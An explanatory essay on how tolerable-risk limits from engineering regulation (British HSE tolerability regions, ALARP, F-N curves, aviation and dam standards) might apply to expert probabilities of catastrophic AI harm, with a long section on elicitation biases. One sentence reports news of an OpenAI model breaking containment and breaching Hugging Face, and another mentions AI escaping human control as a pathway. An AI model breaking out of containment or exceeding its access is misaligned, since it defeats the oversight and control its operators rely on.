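# Setting tolerable limits for catastrophic AI risk from expert probabilities

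## What a limit on catastrophic AI risk is, and why expert probabilities come into it

Authorities that license nuclear plants, dams and aircraft decide how much risk of death these may impose on people. An engineer estimates how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, and the authority compares the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. In recent years governments, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply this procedure to advanced AI, which some of its developers think could kill a great many people. A nuclear engineer can estimate the probability of an accident from the failure records of pumps and valves, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe, so its probability usually comes from asking experts what they believe.

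*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk. Those who rated the risk from AI systems with dangerous capabilities gave, on average, a 21.5% probability of catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The AI risk looks enormous next to the limit in British nuclear rules, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises as treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison with dams, citing the guidelines of two American agencies that manage them, and write that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". In September 2026, Axios'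 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* made the same comparison for general readers, remarking that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

The AI risk may well be intolerable, but comparing these two numbers can't establish that unless they cover the same kind of harm over the same period. The nuclear figure of 1 in 10,000 is the probability of a death from one plant in one year, while the panel's 21.5% is the probability of a catastrophe from any AI system over five years. Dividing the second by the first gives 2,150, but this ratio doesn't measure how far the AI risk exceeds a tolerable level.

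The probability must also be of a kind that suits the limit. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and the 10% mark as a descriptive reference level rather than a threshold. Axios adds that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Finally, the reasons behind the limit must also apply to AI, because a society that accepts a certain risk from reactors in return for electricity has not decided what risk it would accept from AI.

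### The terms

In safety engineering, risk means the probability and severity of a harm taken together. Multiplying the two gives an average, which is useful but doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A machine that kills one person every year and a machine that kills a million people once in a million years have the same average, but few people would regulate them the same way.

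A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. An activity that exceeds the limit may not go ahead unchanged. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards. A developer might decide that any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger protection against misuse before release. The threshold uses ability as a proxy for risk. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, supports this approach because abilities are currently easier to measure than risks. It also concedes that abilities alone may miss how people will use a system once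 it is on the market. Ziosi and colleagues make the same point more forcefully, arguing that a capability test mainly establishes that a harm is possible, while its likelihood also depends on who wants to cause it and what might stop them.

Individual risk is the probability per year that the hazard kills a given person, such as someone who lives beside a reactor. Societal risk is the frequency of single events that kill many people at once, such as dam failures with a thousand or more deaths. An AI hazard can pose a low individual risk and a high societal risk. Suppose an event with a yearly probability of 1% would kill a million people, picked at random from the 8 billion alive. Each person's risk would be about 1 in 800,000 a year, well below the risk of dying on the roads, but a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths would alarm any government. For extinction the two measures agree, because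 everyone's individual risk equals the probability of the event.

The time horizon is the period over which a stated probability applies. If the annual risk is constant, a 2025 forecast of "10% by 2030" implies a risk of about 2.1% per year, while a forecast of "10% by 2100" made the same year implies about 0.14%.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Twice after that, the experts saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

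### Why there is no accident rate to use

Analysts can estimate the frequency of fatal car crashes by counting them. But no AI accident has killed a million people, and a short record without one is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in *n* years, a statistician can rule out with 95% confidence only yearly rates above roughly 3/*n*. Ten years without the event are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 30% a year, and establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without it. This calculation also assumes that the hazard stays the same from year to year, which is plainly false for AI.

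Smaller incidents can be evidence that a particular path to catastrophe is possible, but they don't show how often that path would end in mass death. One example appears in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which reported the panel's results alongside week-old news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime is a partial precedent for some AI harms, but they found no historical base rate for checking estimates of the risk from misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

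Reactor meltdowns are also rare, so nuclear engineers calculate their probability. They reason backwards from the accident to the failures that could cause it (a fault tree) and forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes (an event tree). Much of the input to these trees comes from operating experience. For AI, causal models, historical analogies and expert judgment can substitute for an observed frequency.

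Like the nuclear method, a causal model breaks a route to harm into steps. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who extort money from small firms by locking their data. AI can help them collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. The analyst starts from how often such attacks occur and succeed without AI, estimates what AI adds at each step, and combines the results into an expected loss. This is workable for crimes that happen every day, but there is no data for most of the steps that lead to an engineered pandemic or to an AI system escaping human control.

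Forecasters who use historical analogies take a rate from past events that seem similar. In the published notes of Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters who estimated the chances of possible precursors of existential risk, one member suggests finding a base rate for unforeseen disasters by going through past catastrophes and checking which would have come as a complete surprise. The notes also record a worry that probabilistic reasoning breaks down when the right category is missing from the forecaster's list. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of analogy, because AI might resemble a new weapon, a new disease or the steam engine, and each comparison yields a different rate.

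Both methods still rely on expert judgment, either to pick the analogy or to supply numbers for the steps without data. Ziosi and colleagues accept that elicitation may be necessary where historical data are sparse or absent, but say its proper use and limits remain underexplored for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems).

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" has no agreed meaning in this field, and the thresholds people use differ by many orders of magnitude. The strictest is extinction. A blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), gives the definitions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where extinction meant that 5,000 people or fewer remain, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and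 June 2026, uses nearly the same 10% threshold and, in another question, a far lower one of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also sets its threshold at about 50 people.

| Bar | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer people left alive | 2022 forecasting tournament |
| 10% of humanity dead within five years (about 800 million people) | 2022 tournament; Forecasting Research Institute |
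| More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than 1 million deaths in a year | Samotsvety |
| At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | California's SB 53 |

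The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how many deaths define it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an event causing 50 deaths by 2050. For an event causing 800 million deaths by then, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

Several of these definitions can be met by either deaths or financial damage. The thresholds of 1 million deaths and 50 deaths both have the same financial alternative, $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cost. An expert on the Delphi panel could therefore give a high probability of "catastrophe" while expecting no deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial damage, because it is easy to quantify. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion in their draft after pilot testing showed that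 some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. If much of the 21.5% reflects financial damage, a limit on deaths is the wrong comparison.

These distinctions are often lost in public discussion. The July report by Axios gave the panel's result as a one in five chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons abilities or does harm on a scale "that could kill millions", without mentioning in that sentence that financial harm could also lead to the same score. Its September article listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% for human extinction alongside the 25% that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives to things going "really, really badly", although these are estimates of different events.

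### The promise of a limit

The language of tolerable limits entered AI policy largely through a set of voluntary commitments. UK government officials announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had agreed to them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards were not ready.

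In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

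British safety regulation attaches numbers to the word "intolerable", but the Seoul text gives none. It allows companies to define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating a probability, and most have chosen capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at the follow-up summit in Paris in 2025 were still struggling with how to translate between capability and risk thresholds. By the end of that year, no company had scored as much as 25% for defining its risk tolerance in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), partly because companies used words like "severe" without specifying how to measure them.

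### Four choices behind a verdict

Comparing a probability with a limit involves four choices, any of which can change whether the risk appears to exceed the limit. One is whom to ask, and how. Saeri and colleagues wanted people who knew the technical subject, but they acknowledge that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) do, and that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

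Someone then has to combine the experts' answers into one number. Saeri and colleagues report means, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, and Samotsvety has used the geometric mean. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their mean is 12.3%, their median is 1% and their geometric mean is 1.9%. The activity would therefore exceed a 10% limit if the mean were used, but not if either of the other two were.

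The time horizon matters because many engineering limits apply per year, while forecasters mostly estimate the risk by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Converting between the two requires an assumption about how the hazard changes over time. A constant rate is a fair assumption for a reactor that runs the same way for decades, but for AI it could spread the risk evenly over a century when most of it falls within a few years.

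A risk limit may protect individuals or guard against mass casualties, and it may apply to one installation or to all installations of the same kind. It is clear what a nuclear limit per plant covers, but much less clear whether the AI equivalent of a plant is a single model, a company or the whole industry. Each model's risk may be within the limit while the combined risk of all models exceeds it.

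## How engineering regulators sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

The British limits on industrial risk go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk nuclear stations may impose on workers and the public. HSE published a first version in 1988 and revised it after another inquiry, at Hinkley Point. The revision, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), contains most of the numbers that people quote today. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from the nuclear industry to all the work hazards that HSE regulates.

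HSE uses "acceptable" and "tolerable" to describe different attitudes to risk. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it to get some benefit, and expect whoever controls it to keep watching it and to reduce it further where possible. HSE also held that the final judgement on tolerability belongs to the people who bear the risk and not to experts alone.

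### The three regions and their limits

An activity in the unacceptable region may not go ahead, however large its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons, such as an emergency crew saving lives. An activity in the tolerable region may go ahead if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE does not usually ask for anything more, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

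HSE built the scheme this way because it thought every simpler rule had a serious fault. A fixed limit alone tends to push analysts towards unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis alone sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear for the profit of others. Requiring everyone to use the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

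The boundaries for individual risk are yearly probabilities of death. HSE set the upper limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because it found that this was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced higher risks.

HSE thought the limit for members of the public should clearly be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000. It noted that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, had proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it judged that they could broadly achieve it.

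The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to the risk that a given plant kills a given person. The probability that the plant kills somebody can be much higher. If 1,000 neighbours each independently faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, one of them would die about every ten years.

HSE set the lower boundary, below which a risk is broadly acceptable, at 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public. This was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, and HSE observed that risks of this size do not worry people or change their behaviour. In 2001 it added a comparison with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

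HSE thus based all three numbers on risks that people in Britain were already living with in the 1980s, not on a theory of how much risk is right. It tied them to particular benefits, such as jobs, cheaper goods and electricity. It also called them guidelines to apply with common sense, and admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming and related work, both far below the limit for workers.

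Public concern usually leads to action long before individual risk nears the limit. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, even though the historical death rate in such activities was low. HSE cites this as a case where public expectations outweighed both individual risk and cost-benefit analysis.

### As low as reasonably practicable

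Most regulated risks lie in the middle region, where the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule applies. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a court case that arose after part of an underground roadway gave way and killed a miner. As HSE summarises the judgment, the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must prove this, so an inspector does not have to show that the precaution is worth the sacrifice.

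Suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death, and a new safety system would halve that risk for 20 years. On average, the system would prevent one death (100 × 0.0005 × 20 = 1). In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes. This means an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000. If costs and benefits were weighed equally, spending up to £1 million on the system would be justified, ignoring the discounting of future benefits. Under the gross disproportion test, the employer has to spend more than that.

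Nobody has fixed how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. HSE described gross disproportion as a multiplier, applied to the value of the safety benefit, that increases with the risk. Just below the unacceptable region, an employer must make a considerable effort even for a marginal reduction in risk, while at the bottom of the tolerable region it may not be worth spending anything. The courts never gave values for the multiplier, and HSE wrote that neither regulators nor industry wanted them, because both saw the drawbacks of regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE argued that the lack of a fixed value rarely matters in practice, since safety costs tend to rise in jumps. There is usually a point after which the next improvement costs far more and achieves far less, and the employer can stop there.

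Few employers do the calculation. HSE starts from established good practice in the industry and expects it as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. It assumes that those who adopted the practice struck the right balance between cost and safety. Explicit calculations are for cases such as major investments where no good practice exists. An employer can't justify weaker precautions by a lack of money, because HSE does not count the ability to pay as a legitimate part of the cost.

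ALARP is hardest to apply by calculation to the most severe potential accidents. In 1992 HSE reported that its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for quantified cost-benefit analysis in judging reactor designs. One reason was that the probability and consequences of rare, very large accidents were hard to estimate accurately enough.

### Limits on disasters

An accident that kills hundreds of people at once does harm that measures of individual risk leave out. It can ruin land, disrupt an economy and make people doubt whether the authorities can protect them. HSE would have liked to set a limit on the expected cost of all this harm, but it didn't know how to price the political damage, so it compared nuclear accidents with other disasters that the country already took precautions against.

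HSE's main comparison was with Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. After a large safety study and a round of improvements, analysts put the yearly chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000. HSE also looked at the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. From these "rough comparisons" HSE concluded that society would tolerate a yearly chance of at most about 1 in 1,000 for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and that society aimed for 1 in 5,000 where possible. HSE added that the public might well demand a lower figure for a hazard it was free to refuse, such as nuclear power.

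By 2001 HSE had turned this into a criterion for a single major industrial site. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

The frequency in that rule has changed less than the number of deaths. The main text of the 1992 document paired 1 in 5,000 with more than 1,500 casualties, a word that normally includes the injured. An appendix describes a study of the transport of dangerous goods that started from the Canvey assessment and set the limit at 500 deaths. The 2001 criterion, also based on Canvey, uses 50 deaths, and the passage that sets it out does not explain the change. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, moving from 500 to 50 makes the limit ten times stricter. The firmest part of the derivation is that reports on Canvey went before Parliament and ministers judged the remaining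 risk just tolerable.

HSE also changed its mind about what the limit should cover. The 1988 edition proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992 HSE preferred a limit for each plant, because the government would decide on new stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. It acknowledged that there must be a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but said this number was difficult or impossible to specify.

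### F-N curves and their slopes

To extend a criterion such as "50 deaths, 1 in 5,000" to accidents of other sizes, engineers use an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, they add up the yearly frequencies of all the accidents that would kill N people or more. The sum is F, and the graph of F against N describes the site. The limit is a line on the same graph:

F = C / Nᵃ

C sets the height of the line and *a* sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. Both axes are logarithmic, so the line is straight and has a slope of −*a*. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it must be a hundred times rarer.

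The transport study used a slope of −1, which HSE described as making no specific adjustment for society's aversion to large death tolls. A line of this slope through the British point has C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. For hazardous installations, the Netherlands has used a steeper line, with a slope of −2 and C = 0.001, as a guide value that authorities may depart from if they give reasons. The Dutch line starts at 10 deaths, where the permitted frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and falls to 1 in 10 million a year at 100 deaths.

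An imaginary chemical plant has three possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 2,500. The other two would kill 60 and 400 people, and each has a yearly probability of 1 in 20,000.

| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths at the works | Limit on the British line (slope −1) | Limit on the Dutch line (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
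| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 400 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 160 million |

The works meets HSE's criterion as written, because accidents with 50 or more deaths have a combined frequency of 1 in 10,000, half of what HSE permits. It fails on the extended British line, because an accident with 400 deaths is twice as likely as that line allows. The same accident is 8,000 times as likely as the Dutch line allows.

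Much of that difference comes from the height of the Dutch line, but the slope matters more as the death toll grows. Lines of both slopes drawn through the British point meet at 50 deaths. At 5,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in 500,000 a year on the flatter line and 1 in 50 million on the steeper one. The gap keeps widening, so the choice of slope would largely determine the limit if these lines were extended to billions of deaths.

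### Limits in other industries and countries

Other regulators have chosen different quantities to limit, which makes their figures hard to compare.

| Regime | Limit or goal | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British industry, individual risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | A member of the public, one plant |
| British industry, societal risk | 50 or more deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year | One major industrial site |
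| Dutch hazardous installations | 100 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million a year | One installation |
| US nuclear safety goals | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | An average person living near a plant |
| US Bureau of Reclamation dams | 0.001 deaths a year on average | One dam |
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One kind of catastrophic failure, one aircraft |

The American nuclear regulator adopted its safety goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident (roughly 1 in 2 million a year) and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer (roughly 1 in 500,000 a year). Like the British figures, the goals are set by comparison with everyday risks, but they are aims for the industry as a whole, and a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing them.

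The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the western United States, multiplies the yearly probability of a dam failure by the number of people it would kill. A result above 0.001 deaths a year strengthens the case for repairs. A dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should therefore have a failure probability of no more than 1 in a million a year. The bureau also aims for a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 a year, regardless of how many people live downstream.

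The aviation limit, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes as an example of a risk threshold, looks by far the strictest, but its one in a billion covers only one flight-hour and one kind of catastrophic failure. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours and divided it among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, which gives one in a billion for each. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the standard on all 100 would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of disaster each year. A regulator who borrowed "one in a billion" for another technology without the flight-hour and the division by 100 would set a completely different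 standard.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues as evidence that thresholds vary widely between industries and countries. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the extended British line permits a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, while the Dutch line permits 1 in a billion, which is 10,000 times stricter. British practice may be stricter than its line suggests, because the line marks only where risk becomes unacceptable and operators below it must still apply ALARP. Even so, there is clearly no single engineering standard for accidents of this size that a newcomer could simply adopt.

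### Objections from engineers

Engineers have complained for decades that the scheme is vague. In a 2001 paper on ALARP, structural reliability specialist Robert Melchers argued that its central terms are open to interpretation and questioned how transparent the resulting decisions are to the public. "Reasonable", "practicable" and "tolerable" can mean different things to an operator, an inspector and a family living near the plant.

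HSE replies that the vagueness is deliberate. The courts look at the circumstances of each case, and industry codes fill in the detail. HSE also published its two documents partly to open its reasoning to scrutiny, and it consulted the public on both. This reply is fair for a hazard like an unguarded machine, where inspectors can draw on a century of practice. It is weaker for new hazards, because HSE concedes that good practice may not exist for them.

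In a 1997 paper, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander set out a more technical objection to F-N lines, that judging a site by whether its curve crosses a line can give perverse results. For example, a site breaks the British criterion if its only possible accident would kill exactly 50 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 4,000, although it causes only 0.0125 deaths a year on average. A site whose curve follows the extended British line exactly, from 1 death to 1,000, passes even though it causes an average of about 0.075 deaths a year, six times as many as the first.

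The slope is also disputed. Supporters of a steep line think that a disaster does more damage per death than a small accident, because of the shock and loss of trust that follow. Opponents reply that dying in a disaster is no worse for the victim than dying in a small accident, and that money spent on avoiding rare disasters could save more lives elsewhere. HSE has sympathised with both sides. In 1992 it listed society's extra aversion to multiple deaths among the costs a full calculation should include, but the line it described left that aversion out. No measurement of the extra damage has settled which slope is right.

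HSE defends F-N curves only as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else". The criterion of 50 deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Both of those accidents are much more similar to one at a chemical works than an AI catastrophe would be.

### Hazards whose probability is very uncertain

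Even for reactors, HSE did not treat the calculated probabilities as exact. It wrote that a calculated 1 in a million chance of a plant failing in a year should be taken to mean a chance about a hundred times lower than the kind people can judge from experience, such as the risk of dying in a car. Because nobody can be sure that the analysts have thought of every failure, HSE widened its estimate for a large release of radioactivity in 1988 from 1 in a million to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. It was similarly cautious about software, which is too complex to test exhaustively. The lowest failure rate that anyone could justifiably claim for a safety-critical computer system was one in 10,000 demands, so HSE insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup.

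A tenfold margin makes sense when engineers understand most of the machine. For less well understood hazards, HSE's 2001 document has a different procedure, based on the precautionary principle. It applies when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A good reason can be a close resemblance to a known hazard or a sound theoretical account of how the harm would come about.

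Depending on how uncertain they are, analysts then construct scenarios ranging from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. The harder it is to estimate the likelihood, the less they rely on it. At the extreme, they assume the event will happen and look only at its consequences. If scientists suspect a chemical causes cancer, for example, HSE can assume it does and impose very strict controls. Irreversible harm and harm to future generations call for even stricter measures, and where the benefits can't justify the risk, HSE will consider a ban. It also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however small the probability.

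So a regulator who followed HSE's own advice on a severe and poorly understood hazard would assume that the event will happen, rather than compare a best guess at its probability with the 1 in 5,000 limit. This has a large drawback, because analysts who make that assumption cannot distinguish a hazard with a 1% chance of disaster from one with a chance of one in a billion, as long as there is a plausible account of how each could cause disaster. Regulators need that distinction to allocate a limited budget and to weigh a ban against the benefits that would be lost.

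When analysts have rival models of a hazard and no practical way to test them, HSE calls expert judgement "paramount". It says that confidence in the result depends on how the organisers choose the experts and deal with their biases.

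## How expert probabilities are elicited and combined

Engineers were collecting expert judgements in a structured way by about 1975, according to an overview cited in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017). In a full elicitation, the organisers choose a panel, define the event, train the experts and collect private estimates. The experts then exchange reasons and revise their answers, and the organisers pool the results. Decisions at any of these steps can change the final probability, sometimes by a factor of ten.

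### Choosing the panel

No one is an obvious expert on AI catastrophes in the way that someone who has worked with valves is an expert on valve failures. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI, for example, involves machine learning, virology, terrorism and public health, and few people know more than one of these fields well. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend diverse panels so that individual biases average out. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, however large the panel is.

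Knowing a subject helps people state probabilities about it, but doesn't guarantee that they do it well. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a test in which teachers at a technical institution gave better calibrated and more informative answers to technical questions than their students did. But *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 530 experts in 49 professional studies, about three quarters of whom failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level.

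Recruitment can bias a panel too. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI and national security, recruited its 33 participants through the project team and then through earlier recruits. This "snowball" method is quick, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

Even a broad invitation can produce a lopsided panel if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 900 put it at 1%. The average across all 1,000 is 1.9%. If 40% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, the average of the 130 replies is 3.8%, about twice as high. The organisers can check whether the people who declined differ in seniority or field, but they can't see what probabilities those people would have given.

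The answer may also depend largely on who counts as an expert. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they thought the risk was high. People who build AI systems may have chosen theirs because they thought it was low, and they also have a financial interest in AI. No neutral definition of "expert" removes this problem, but organisers can at least report each group's answers separately.

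### From the question to the revised answer

An event is well defined if an outsider could later confirm it or rule it out. Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to describe a thought experiment, a measurement that would settle the question if anyone could carry it out. The definition of an AI catastrophe has to specify a death toll, a deadline and how large a part AI must play. Otherwise, if terrorists release a virus after asking a chatbot for help with one step, some experts will count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and others won't. The organisers also have to say whether the experts should assume new safeguards.

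In training, experts usually answer practice questions and see the correct answers, so that they learn how often they are wrong when they say they are 90% certain. They then give their real estimates in private, because otherwise the first or most senior person to speak can influence everyone else.

When the experts compare answers, they often find that they read the question differently. One may have been thinking of a single company's models and another of the whole industry. They can also share evidence, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made group forecasts more accurate. But discussion can also make estimates converge without adding any knowledge, for example when one confident speaker persuades the others. To reduce this effect, organisers usually collect the revised estimates in private too.

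### Biases in the numbers people give

Psychologists have found several ways that a question's wording or format changes the answer, including anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. An example figure in a survey's instructions could have the same effect, as could the group average that experts see before they revise their estimates.

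People also tend to overstate small probabilities. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans overestimated the number of deaths from rare causes and underestimated the number from common ones. They thought botulism killed more people than lightning, which actually killed 52 times as many. Rounding can make this worse. An expert who believes the probability is 0.03% but must answer in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1%. Because 0% suggests the event is impossible, the expert may well choose 1%, which is about 33 times the probability they believe.

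When people judge their own knowledge, they can instead underestimate the chance that they are wrong. In a 1977 study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people who gave odds of a million to one that an answer was right were wrong several times in a hundred. An expert's estimate of "one in a million" is therefore not safe to take literally either.

Many people give nearly the same probability for a short period as for a longer one. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes an experiment in which Barbara Mellers asked some forecasters how likely the Syrian government was to fall within three months and asked others about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. At a constant rate, 40% over three months implies 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, and their six-month answer was much closer to the 28% that a constant rate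 implies. If AI experts behave like the ordinary forecasters, their answers for shorter periods will convert to much higher annual rates than their answers for longer ones.

Partition dependence is the tendency to spread probability evenly over whatever categories the question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when people divide probability among n events, their estimates are biased towards 1/n. They suggest that people start from an even split and don't adjust it enough. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives an example from earlier research. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people think of two possibilities and give estimates closer to 1/2. Asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they think of seven days and give estimates closer to 1/7, although the event is the same.

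The effect holds up fairly well. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the original experiments with 603 Americans and mostly found it again, though it was weaker. In a 2013 study summarised by The Journalist's Resource, Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues also found it in prediction market prices, even though traders lose money if they misjudge probabilities.

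Suppose an expert believes that the probability of catastrophe is 1% but gives a 20% weight to an even split across the boxes on the form. With two boxes, the expert would answer 10.8% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%). With five boxes the answer would be 4.8%, and with ten it would be 2.8%. The 20% weight is invented, but people seem to be drawn more strongly to an even split when they know little about the subject, so there is reason to expect this effect with AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues' panellists spread their points over five levels of severity, so an even split would have put 20% on catastrophe. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is close to that figure. This may be a coincidence, but we can't tell from the answers alone how much of the 21.5% comes from the form.

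### Surveys, Delphi, IDEA, tournaments and Cooke's model

The main procedures differ in how many of the steps they include and whether anyone checks the experts against known answers.

| Procedure | Exchange of reasons | Revision | Check against known answers | Usual way of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | None | None | Rarely | Mean or median |
| Delphi | Anonymous, usually written | Over several rounds | Rarely | Mean or median |
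| IDEA | Open discussion | One second round | Optional | Mean |
| Forecasting tournament | Often within teams | At any time before the question closes | Yes, as events occur | Often weighted by track record |
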